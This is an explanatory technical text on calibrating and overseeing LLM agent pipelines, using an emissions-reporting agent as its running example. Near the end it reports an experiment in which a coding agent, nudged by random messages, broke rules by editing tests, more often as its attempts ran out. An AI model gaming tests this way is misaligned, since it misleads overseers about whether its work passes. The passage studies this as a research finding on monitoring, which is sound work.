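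Their method sets a separate threshold for each role. In replays of recorded runs from six models, it reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.7% to zero. But it also blocked or changed 30.6% of the harmless fields, and the agents' task success fell from 35.1% to 9.9% when the method rejected flagged calls. Task success was 25.2% when the method restored the trusted value instead, although nobody reran the agents to see what they would do next.

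Rare roles have too little data for a separate guarantee. Passwords and other credentials had at most 22 calibration fields, which can't support a limit below 1/23, or 4.3%, so the researchers pooled credentials with other high-risk roles. The 1% limit then applies to the group, and the rate for credentials alone could exceed it. Several fields from one run may also share an error, in which case they provide less evidence than the same number of independent fields.

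In a model cascade, a cheap model answers first and passes the question to a more expensive one if its confidence is too low. The error limits for separate stages add up exactly, because the cascade accepts at most one model's answer and any accepted error therefore belongs to a single stage. The emissions agent's steps are different, because two of them can fail in the same run.

*Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to give each model its own share of the total error allowance. A model passes if (m + 1)/(n + 1) is within its share, where m is the number of wrong answers it accepted on n held-out questions. If any model fails, a fallback replaces the cascade.

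The main results use a total allowance of 45%, which is very loose. The strictest allowances that passed certification were between 30% and 40%, depending on the benchmark. On all three benchmarks, the middle of the three models alone was cheaper and more accurate than the certified cascade. The fallback's errors count as zero loss, so a cascade that fails certification still satisfies the limit, however bad the fallback's answers are.

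The results on MMLU, a set of exam questions, also raise doubts about exchangeability. On the certification questions, the three models' accepted errors add up to about 40%, while the rate on the test questions was 16.7%. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large with about 300 questions in each set. The error rate was lower on the test questions, which is the safe direction, but it could as easily be higher in another case.

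### Splitting an error between two stages

Zhang, Amin and Perakis (2026), in *Decomposition-Based Modular Conformal Prediction for Two-Stage Modeling*, divide the error in a result between the two stages that produced it. Suppose an invoice shows 1,000 litres and the correct emission factor is 2.7 kg per litre, so the true emissions are 2,700 kg. In the first stage, the agent misreads the invoice as 960 litres. In the second, it applies a factor of 2.5 and gets 2,400 kg, an error of 300 kg. With the correct litres, the second stage would have given 2,500 kg, so its own error is 200 kg. The first stage's error is the difference between the two, 100 kg.

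The total error is never larger than the sum of the two parts, so the firm can calibrate each part separately and add the two thresholds. If the first part exceeds its threshold in at most a share c of cases and the second in at most a share d, the range contains the true value in at least 1 − c − d of cases. With c and d both at 5%, coverage is at least 90%. This is the Bonferroni correction again, but the thresholds are in kilograms, so the firm can see which stage needs the wider allowance.

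The attribution can fail when errors cancel. If the agent reads 1,160 litres in the same example, the result is 2,900 kg. The total error is 200 kg, the same as the second stage's own error, so none of it is attributed to the first stage, even though the litres figure is 16% too high. The coverage guarantee still holds, but the firm might conclude that its invoice reader is accurate.

Adding two thresholds tends to make the range too wide, so Zhang and colleagues also multiply each by a weight between 0 and 1. They test many pairs of weights on a further set of cases and keep only those with strong evidence of sufficient coverage. If no pair passes, the method gives no range, which can mean the models need retraining. An adaptive version updates the weights as new results arrive. They tested this version on forecasts of US used-car prices, where one model predicted supply-chain indicators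 and another used them to predict prices. When the pandemic disrupted the market in 2020, it maintained its coverage better than three other adaptive methods, though its ranges were 3% to 21% wider on average.

The experiments used forecasting models, and an agent pipeline may not be able to meet the method's requirements. Calibration needs both the true intermediate value and the true final result for every case. A firm can get the true number of litres from an accountant, but many agent steps have no single correct output.

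The table compares the six methods.

| Method | What the firm calibrates | What has to be exchangeable | What it shows about the source of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASC | The largest step score | Runs | Nothing |
| ToolChain-CRC | Failure anywhere in an accepted run | Runs | Failure rates by type of step, with no separate guarantee |
| G-CARB | Harm before the agent stops | Runs | Nothing by step |
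| Role-stratified control | Wrong values in each kind of field | Fields with the same role | Violation rate by role |
| CompCRC (the cascade method) | Errors accepted from each model | Questions | How much of its allowance each model uses |
| Two-stage decomposition | Each stage's part of the error | Cases with known intermediate values | The size of each stage's error |

### When old runs stop being a guide

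Calibrating on whole runs allows steps to depend on one another, but it reduces the number of calibration cases. If the firm has only ten past years to calibrate on, it can't guarantee an error rate below 1/11, or 9.1%, even if the agent got all ten right. Each additional run takes computing time and requires someone to establish the right answer. ToolChain-CRC also needs a label for every step.

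New suppliers or a model update can also break the exchangeability between past years and this one. Rahman and colleagues state the standard result that the expected loss is then at most α + D, where D is the total variation distance between the distributions of old and new cases. This distance is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two distributions. If D is 10%, a 5% limit becomes 15%. The firm rarely knows D and needs new labelled cases to estimate it.

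Opoku and Banahene estimate the effect of drift by measuring how much new runs differ from old ones in features such as their tool calls. In one test, their margin for drift and limited data was 67.5 percentage points, on top of a target of 8%. The observed risk stayed at 0.3% only because the method stopped 97.7% of runs. The margin is close to worthless as a guarantee, but it is useful as a warning that the old calibration no longer applies.

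An agent's behaviour can also invalidate the calibration, because its actions determine what it sees next. Yu and colleagues show that replaying old runs gives correct results if the gate does nothing until it stops the agent. If the gate warns the agent or prompts it to try again, the agent may take a path that no recorded run contains. A firm that adds a rule to reread doubtful invoices therefore needs to collect new runs with that rule in place.

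### Targets that no method can certify

Some limits are out of reach however much calibration data the firm has. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, considers a stricter kind of limit, on the error rate among the outputs that the system accepts. If a share μ of all outputs is wrong and the target α is lower, the system has to hold back at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

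of its outputs. Suppose the agent misreads 20 of 100 poor scans and the firm wants at most 5% errors among the figures it accepts. Even if it holds back 15 scans and all of them are misreadings, five errors remain among 85 figures, or 5.9%. The formula gives a minimum of 15.8%, so it has to hold back 16. That assumes a doubt score that ranks every misreading above every correct figure. With a realistic score, the firm has to hold back more.

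Kotte tested six open models on eight datasets for tasks such as extracting names, answering questions and filling in structured records. On one set of factual questions, the models were wrong 80% of the time on average, so they would have to withhold at least 78% of their answers to meet a 10% error target. Across 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target, the most successful of three statistical tests certified only 80. None of the 80 exceeded its target error rate on the test data. Larger models could meet more of the targets because they made fewer errors.

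When Kotte calibrated a threshold on one dataset and used it on another, the guarantees failed in 14 of 16 transfers because the error rate exceeded the target. A method that adjusts its threshold after each result also failed in 14 of 16, at every adjustment speed Kotte tried. A monitor that received the right answer for every input, including those it held back, never exceeded the target.

Kotte proves that this extra feedback is necessary if the data can change in any way. A system that learns only whether its accepted outputs were right can't guarantee the limit at all times, unless it accepts nothing. The emissions agent would have this problem if the accountant checked only the figures the agent accepted. Full feedback means checking the rejected scans too, which removes much of the benefit of having the agent read them.

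### An error allowance and an uncertainty budget

A conformal error allowance and a GUM uncertainty budget both divide a total among the steps. The firm sets the allowance by deciding how often it will tolerate failure, whereas the budget shows how much uncertainty comes from each input, based on evidence about that input. If the firm splits a 10% allowance equally, the search, the reading and the emission factor each get 3.3% before anyone knows which of them fails most. In the budget for the 12,000-litre delivery, the litres contribute 972 kg and the factor contributes 648 kg. If the publisher releases a factor with half the uncertainty, the factor's entry in the budget falls to 324 kg, but its error allowance stays at 3.3%.

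Error allowances add directly because they limit the chance that anything fails, whereas the GUM adds the squares of unrelated uncertainties. CompCRC comes closer to showing where errors arise, because it compares each model's actual errors with its allowance. On MMLU, the first two models used 98% of their allowances and the third used 38%. The two-stage decomposition comes closer still because it measures each stage's error in the units of the result, but it doesn't account for errors that cancel.

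Conformal methods need cases with known answers, which the firm can get for litres but not for the emission factor. For the factor, a GUM budget can use the publisher's tolerance instead. But a budget can omit a source of error without anyone noticing, whereas a conformal range reflects every error that shows up in the calibration cases, even if nobody has identified it.

The firm can use conformal prediction to check its uncertainty budget for the litres. Suppose the accountant reads 39 invoices, and the firm divides the size of each of the agent's errors by the standard uncertainty in the budget. For a 95% range, it takes the 38th smallest ratio. If the errors follow a bell curve and the budget is right, this ratio should be about 2, the usual coverage factor. If it is 3.1, the range for the 12,000-litre delivery should be 3.1 × 360, or about 1,120 litres either way, instead of 720. The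 firm should also look for sources of error missing from the budget, starting with the invoices that have the largest ratios.

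## Deciding when to accept, check or hand over a result

Once the firm knows how uncertain its 135-tonne figure is, it can publish the figure, pay someone to check part of it, or give the whole job to an accountant. The best choice depends on that uncertainty, the cost of a check, and how much harm a wrong figure would do.

### Answering only the safer cases

Selective prediction means answering only when confidence passes a threshold, and otherwise abstaining or handing the task over. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 runs and gets 200 of them wrong. If a threshold keeps 600 results, of which 30 are wrong, coverage (the share of runs that get an answer) is 60%, and the error rate among those answers falls from 20% to 5%.

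Of the other 400 results, 170 are wrong and 230 are right. If the accountant reviews them all, more than half of that work goes into results that needed no correction.

A risk–coverage curve plots the error rate among accepted results against coverage at every possible threshold. Suppose 20% of all results are wrong. If the confidence score is no better than guessing, the curve is flat at 20%. If the score ranks every right result above every wrong one, the error rate stays at zero up to 80% coverage, then climbs to 20% at full coverage. Lin and colleagues recommend judging a score by the whole curve instead of a single threshold. A score may identify the safest tenth of the results well but rank the rest badly.

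### When a review pays for itself

The curve shows which trade-offs are possible, and the firm can use Chow's rule (1970) to choose one. Suppose a review costs 1 and always catches an error, while an error that gets through costs 10. Accepting a result that has a probability p of being wrong costs 10p on average, so a review is cheaper whenever p is above 10%.

The table applies these costs to the 1,000 runs.

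| Policy | Reviews | Errors that get through | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Review everything | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Review the 400 least certain | 400 | 30 | 700 |
| Review the 500 least certain | 500 | 15 | 650 |

The last row assumes that 15 of the 30 remaining errors are among the 100 least certain of the 600 accepted results. Reviewing those 100 results costs 100 and saves 150. The rule applies to each result's own probability of error, so some results can need a review even though the average error rate across the 600 is only 5%.

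If the reviewer catches only 80% of errors, the threshold rises to 12.5%, because a review now saves 8p instead of 10p. The rule also works only if the probabilities are calibrated, since an agent that states 95% confidence after every run would never trigger a review.

A reviewer may also struggle with the same cases as the agent. Lin and colleagues describe a refinement called learning to defer, in which the system hands over a case only if the agent's expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the cost of asking. Suppose an error costs 10 and asking the accountant costs 1. If the agent has a 50% chance of misreading a ruined scan and the accountant has a 45% chance, asking saves only 0.5 on average, so the system should not hand over the scan. If the chances are 20% and 2% on a clearer scan, asking saves 1.8, so the system should hand it over, even though the agent is less likely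 to misread it than the ruined one.

### Results close to a limit

Chow's rule suits results that are either right or wrong. For a number that has to stay below a limit, JCGM has a guide to conformity assessment. If the errors follow a bell curve, the probability that the true value is below an upper limit T is

p = Φ((T − y) / u)

where y is the estimate, u is its standard uncertainty, and Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its mean.

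Suppose the firm's limit is 140 tonnes. With an estimate of 135 tonnes and a standard uncertainty of 2.73 tonnes, z is 1.83 and the firm has a 96.6% chance of being under the limit. The simplest policy, accepting any estimate below 140 tonnes, would pass an estimate of 139.9 tonnes despite a nearly 50% chance that the true figure is over the limit.

A guard band prevents this by setting the acceptance limit inside the real one. A common width is the expanded uncertainty, 2u, which here is about 5.5 tonnes and puts the acceptance limit at 134.5 tonnes. If an estimate passes, the true value has at most a 2.3% chance of being over 140 tonnes. The firm's estimate of 135 tonnes narrowly fails, so the firm should reduce the uncertainty before declaring that it complies.

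The right width for the guard band depends on costs, as Chow's threshold does. If the firm would accept a 10% chance of being over the limit, the guard band need only be 1.28u, or 3.5 tonnes, and a result of 135 tonnes passes easily. A guard band of 2u makes sense if a false declaration costs at least 44 times as much as a check.

A regulator that wants to fine the firm would put the guard band on the other side of the limit. With a guard band of 5.5 tonnes, it would need an estimate above 145.5 tonnes. An estimate between 134.5 and 145.5 tonnes gives neither the firm nor the regulator strong evidence. JCGM gives the example of police using a radar with a standard uncertainty of 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver broke a limit of 100 km/h, they need a reading of about 107 km/h.

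Guard bands involve the same trade-off as selective prediction. In another of JCGM's examples, a machine makes 100 resistors, of which 10 are out of tolerance. An inspection with slightly narrowed limits accepts 84, including one faulty resistor, and rejects 16, including seven good ones. Narrowing the limits further would let fewer faulty resistors through but reject more good ones.

A guard band covers only the uncertainty included in u. JCGM assumes that the measurer has already corrected for every known systematic effect. If the agent's search missed 3% of the fuel and nobody corrected for it, the best estimate should be 139 tonnes, with a roughly 40% chance of exceeding the 140-tonne limit. The smudged invoice also needs separate treatment. If it shows 740 litres instead of 140, the chance of exceeding the limit rises from 3.4% to about 11%. If that reading has a 20% probability, the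 overall chance is about 5%.

### Stopping partway through a run

An agent can also abstain in the middle of a run, but each step that can abstain makes the run less likely to finish. If each of ten steps has an independent 5% chance of abstaining and ending the run, only about 60% of runs finish (0.95¹⁰). More finish if the abstentions cluster in the same difficult jobs. For 90% of runs to finish with independent abstentions, each step could abstain only about 1% of the time.

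Handing over one step instead of the whole job avoids most of this loss. If a litres figure is doubtful, the accountant can supply the correct one and the agent can carry on, so every run can finish. At the same 5% rate per step, the accountant gets an average of one question for every two ten-step runs.

Lin and colleagues note that risk–coverage curves leave out the work wasted when a run abstains partway through. A run that stops at the first step counts the same as one that stops at the tenth, although the later stop wastes nine steps of work.

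Some actions also can't be undone, so a warning is useful only if it comes while someone can still fix the problem. The accountant can change the agent's total before it goes to the regulator, but afterwards can only send a correction. If the agent waits to ask for help, it may get more evidence about whether it needs any, but it may also take an irreversible action in the meantime.

The firm can rely less on warnings by requiring a person to approve irreversible actions before the agent takes them. This works even if the agent is confidently wrong, and it also helps when the agent is uncertain but acts anyway. Lin and colleagues describe a benchmark on which robotic agents tended to go ahead despite uncertainty about what they saw or could physically do. They suggest that a model may produce a useful uncertainty signal that the part of the system choosing actions doesn't use.

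Where the doubt is about what the user wants, the agent can ask. One method that Lin and colleagues cover chooses the question with the largest expected reduction in entropy:

expected gain = H(intent) − average of H(intent | answer)

The agent asks only if the information gain is worth the interruption. Choosing questions by entropy alone can favour trivial ones. If the agent is equally unsure whether to include leased vans and whether to report in tonnes or kilograms, asking either question would gain 1 bit of information. But including the vans changes the total by 13.5 tonnes, while the choice of unit changes nothing of substance. The firm should weight the gain by how much the answer would change the result. Asking also helps only when the user knows the answer. The manager can decide whether to include the vans but probably can't supply a better diesel factor.

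### Equal risk, different action

All the risk thresholds so far rest on the assumption that help is more worthwhile when failure is more likely. *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can be wrong. It defines the advantage of an intervention as the expected utility of intervening now minus the expected utility of letting the agent continue.

Suppose two runs of the emissions agent each have an 82% chance of failure. In run A, the agent can't read several scans, but the accountant has the paper originals. In run B, the supplier has gone out of business and nobody has the missing invoices. A right total scores 10, a wrong one scores −10, and stopping scores 0. Handing over subtracts 1 from the score. The accountant would succeed 90% of the time in run A and 20% in run B.

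| | Continue | Hand over | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | −6.4 | 7 | 0 |
| Run B | −6.4 | −7 | 0 |

The firm should hand over run A and stop run B. No threshold on the risk score can do both, because both runs have the same score. Recalibration doesn't help, since it would change both scores to the same new value. Chow's rule avoids the problem only because it assumes that a review has the same value in every case.

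To measure the advantage, Zhang and colleagues replayed runs to a chosen point and tried each available action from there. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, the agent could continue, hand over to an expert that knew the solution, or quit. When the predicted failure risk was above 0.7, handing over was the best action at 46% of points and quitting was best at 48%.

Two controllers used the same inputs and the same kind of model but learned to predict different things. The one that predicted failure lost an average of 0.51 in utility compared with the best action at each point, while the one that predicted the value of handing over lost 0.09. In a separate test, rescaling a confidence score cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not improve the decisions.

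A perfect expert is unrealistic, so they also ran 300 new household tasks with GPT-5.4 taking over when called.

| Policy | Runs handed over | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over when failure looks likely | 48% | 37% |
| Hand over or quit according to predicted value | 35% | 45% |
| Always hand over | 100% | 40% |

The value-based controller did better with fewer handovers, but its average utility was only 0.03 higher than quitting every task at the start would give, on a scale where success scores 1 and failure scores -1. The test also can't separate the benefit of better handovers from the benefit of better decisions to quit.

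The benefit of this approach depends on the intervention used. When the same model checked its own answer, the improvement on two sets of reasoning questions was only 0.02 to 0.03. When the researchers replaced that check with the correct answer, the improvement rose from about 0.03 to 0.13 on school maths problems but hardly changed on HotpotQA. The weak intervention therefore probably explains the small gain in maths, while the failure score may already have been good enough for HotpotQA.

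Replaying each point with an extra action roughly doubled the resources needed to collect the data. In a separate household test, a quarter of the extra replays gave 92% of the benefit.

### Passing doubtful cases to a stronger model

The firm could send doubtful scans to a stronger, more expensive model before it involves the accountant. In such a cascade, the stronger model sees mostly hard cases, so its usual error rate understates how often it will be wrong. Suppose it would misread 100 of 1,000 scans, and 80 of those 100 are among the 400 that the cheaper model passes on. Its error rate on the scans it receives is then 20%, twice its overall rate.

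Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling*, account for this by modelling the confidences of all the models together. They calibrate each model's confidence and then use a copula, a function that describes how two quantities vary together, for each pair of neighbouring models. They assume that a model's confidence depends on earlier models only through the one just before it. The resulting formula predicts the cascade's error rate and cost for any set of thresholds, so a computer can search for the thresholds that minimise

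error rate + λ × average cost

where λ sets how much the firm cares about cost.

They tested this on six benchmarks of single questions, including exam questions, maths and summaries. For cascades of three or more models, the joint model improved the overall trade-off between error and cost by an average of 4.3% over Bayesian optimisation, a standard way to search for good settings. With 30 or fewer training examples, the improvement was 10.2%. A joint model therefore helps most when labelled cases are scarce, as they are for the firm. However, the gains are modest and the tests didn't involve agents.

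The assumptions held better for pairs of Llama models, where the copulas failed a statistical test of fit in 1.7% of cases, than for pairs of Qwen and OpenAI models, where they failed in 22%. Some models' probabilities also varied too little for thresholds to be of much use. GPT-4o mini assigned a probability of exactly 1 to its answer on 46% of one benchmark's questions, so no threshold could separate right from wrong among those answers.

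The cost of the confidence signal matters too. Zellinger and Thomson rejected repeated sampling because the largest Llama model cost about 15 times as much as a small one. Asking the small model 15 times to see whether its answers agree would cost about as much as asking the large model once.

### Choosing which step to check

An uncertainty budget shows where a person's time would reduce the final uncertainty most. For the 135-tonne result, the emission factor contributes a standard uncertainty of 2.7 tonnes and small reading errors contribute 0.4 tonnes. The smudged invoice has a 20% chance of adding 1.62 tonnes, which gives a standard uncertainty of 1.62 × √(0.2 × 0.8), or 0.65 tonnes. The three combine in quadrature to 2.81 tonnes. The times in the table are invented.

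| Check | Time | Uncertainty afterwards | Reduction per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the delivery note for the smudged invoice | 5 minutes | 2.73 tonnes | 0.9 tonnes |
| Get supplier data that halves the factor's uncertainty | 4 hours | 1.55 tonnes | 0.3 tonnes |
| Reread the other 99 invoices | 5 hours | 2.78 tonnes | 0.006 tonnes |

The firm should check the delivery note first because that takes little time. Rereading the other invoices isn't worthwhile for this purpose, although it might reveal a large misreading that the 0.4 tonnes doesn't account for. The firm should recalculate after each check because the contributions to the uncertainty add as squares. Once the factor's uncertainty is halved, settling the smudged invoice reduces the total uncertainty by 0.14 tonnes instead of 0.08.

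The check that reduces uncertainty most per hour may still not settle the decision. With a limit of 140 tonnes and a guard band of 2u, finding the delivery note leaves the acceptance limit at 134.5 tonnes, so a total of 135 still fails. With both the delivery note and the better factor, the acceptance limit rises to about 137.2 tonnes. The firm would then pass whether the smudged invoice showed 140 litres or 740, provided the supplier's factor was also 2.7. If the supplier's factor was 2.75, the total would be at least 137.5 tonnes and the firm would fail. With a limit of 200 tonnes, none of these checks would be worth making.

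For steps that are either right or wrong, the firm can compare how much each check raises the success rate per hour of checking. In the earlier example, perfect retrieval raised the success rate by 12 percentage points and perfect arithmetic raised it by 4. If an accountant needs an hour to check the retrieval and catches three quarters of its failures, that check gains 9 points an hour. Checking the arithmetic with code might take five minutes and gain nearly all of the 4 points, so it should come first.

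These gains depend on the check working as planned. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of checks directly by choosing at random, before each tool call, whether a stronger model, GPT-6 Luna, would review it. Random selection matters because a firm that reviews only doubtful steps will see more failures among the reviewed runs, which could make useful reviews look harmful.

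In a simulated phone environment, with GPT-5 nano as the agent, reviewing calls related to time and calculations raised the score by 1.8 points, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 3.8. Within that group, reviewing the calls that build a timestamp raised it by 6.9 points, with an interval from 1.2 to 12.6. The result for a broad category can therefore obscure the one step worth checking. But the researchers compared 49 groups without adjusting the intervals, and two or three of them would exclude zero by chance even if reviews had no effect, so the timestamp result needs a separate trial.

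On customer-service tasks in an online shop, reviews helped the same agent with order cancellations and item changes, but their effect on payment changes was unclear. The team also used 2,280 randomised runs to estimate the benefit of nine policies, such as reviewing every request for order details, and all nine estimates were positive. When the team tested each policy directly, using 456 runs per policy, eight of the nine results fell within the intervals from the randomised data. The agents were small, so reviews by a much stronger model may have helped them more than they would help a leading agent.

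The same design can show when an agent is most vulnerable. Sawarni and colleagues gave a coding agent random messages that encouraged it to break the rules by editing the tests. The messages raised violations by 3.3 points after its first failed attempt and by 9.4 points when it had one attempt left. The intervals overlap, but the pattern suggests watching an agent more closely as it runs out of attempts.

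If the firm can check only one step per run, it should choose the step where a check is expected to improve the result most. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) derives this rule for an AI that advises human chess players. The rule is easy to apply to a finished run, when all the steps can be compared. During a run, the firm has to decide whether to use its one check on the smudged invoice before it knows whether a more serious doubt will come up later.
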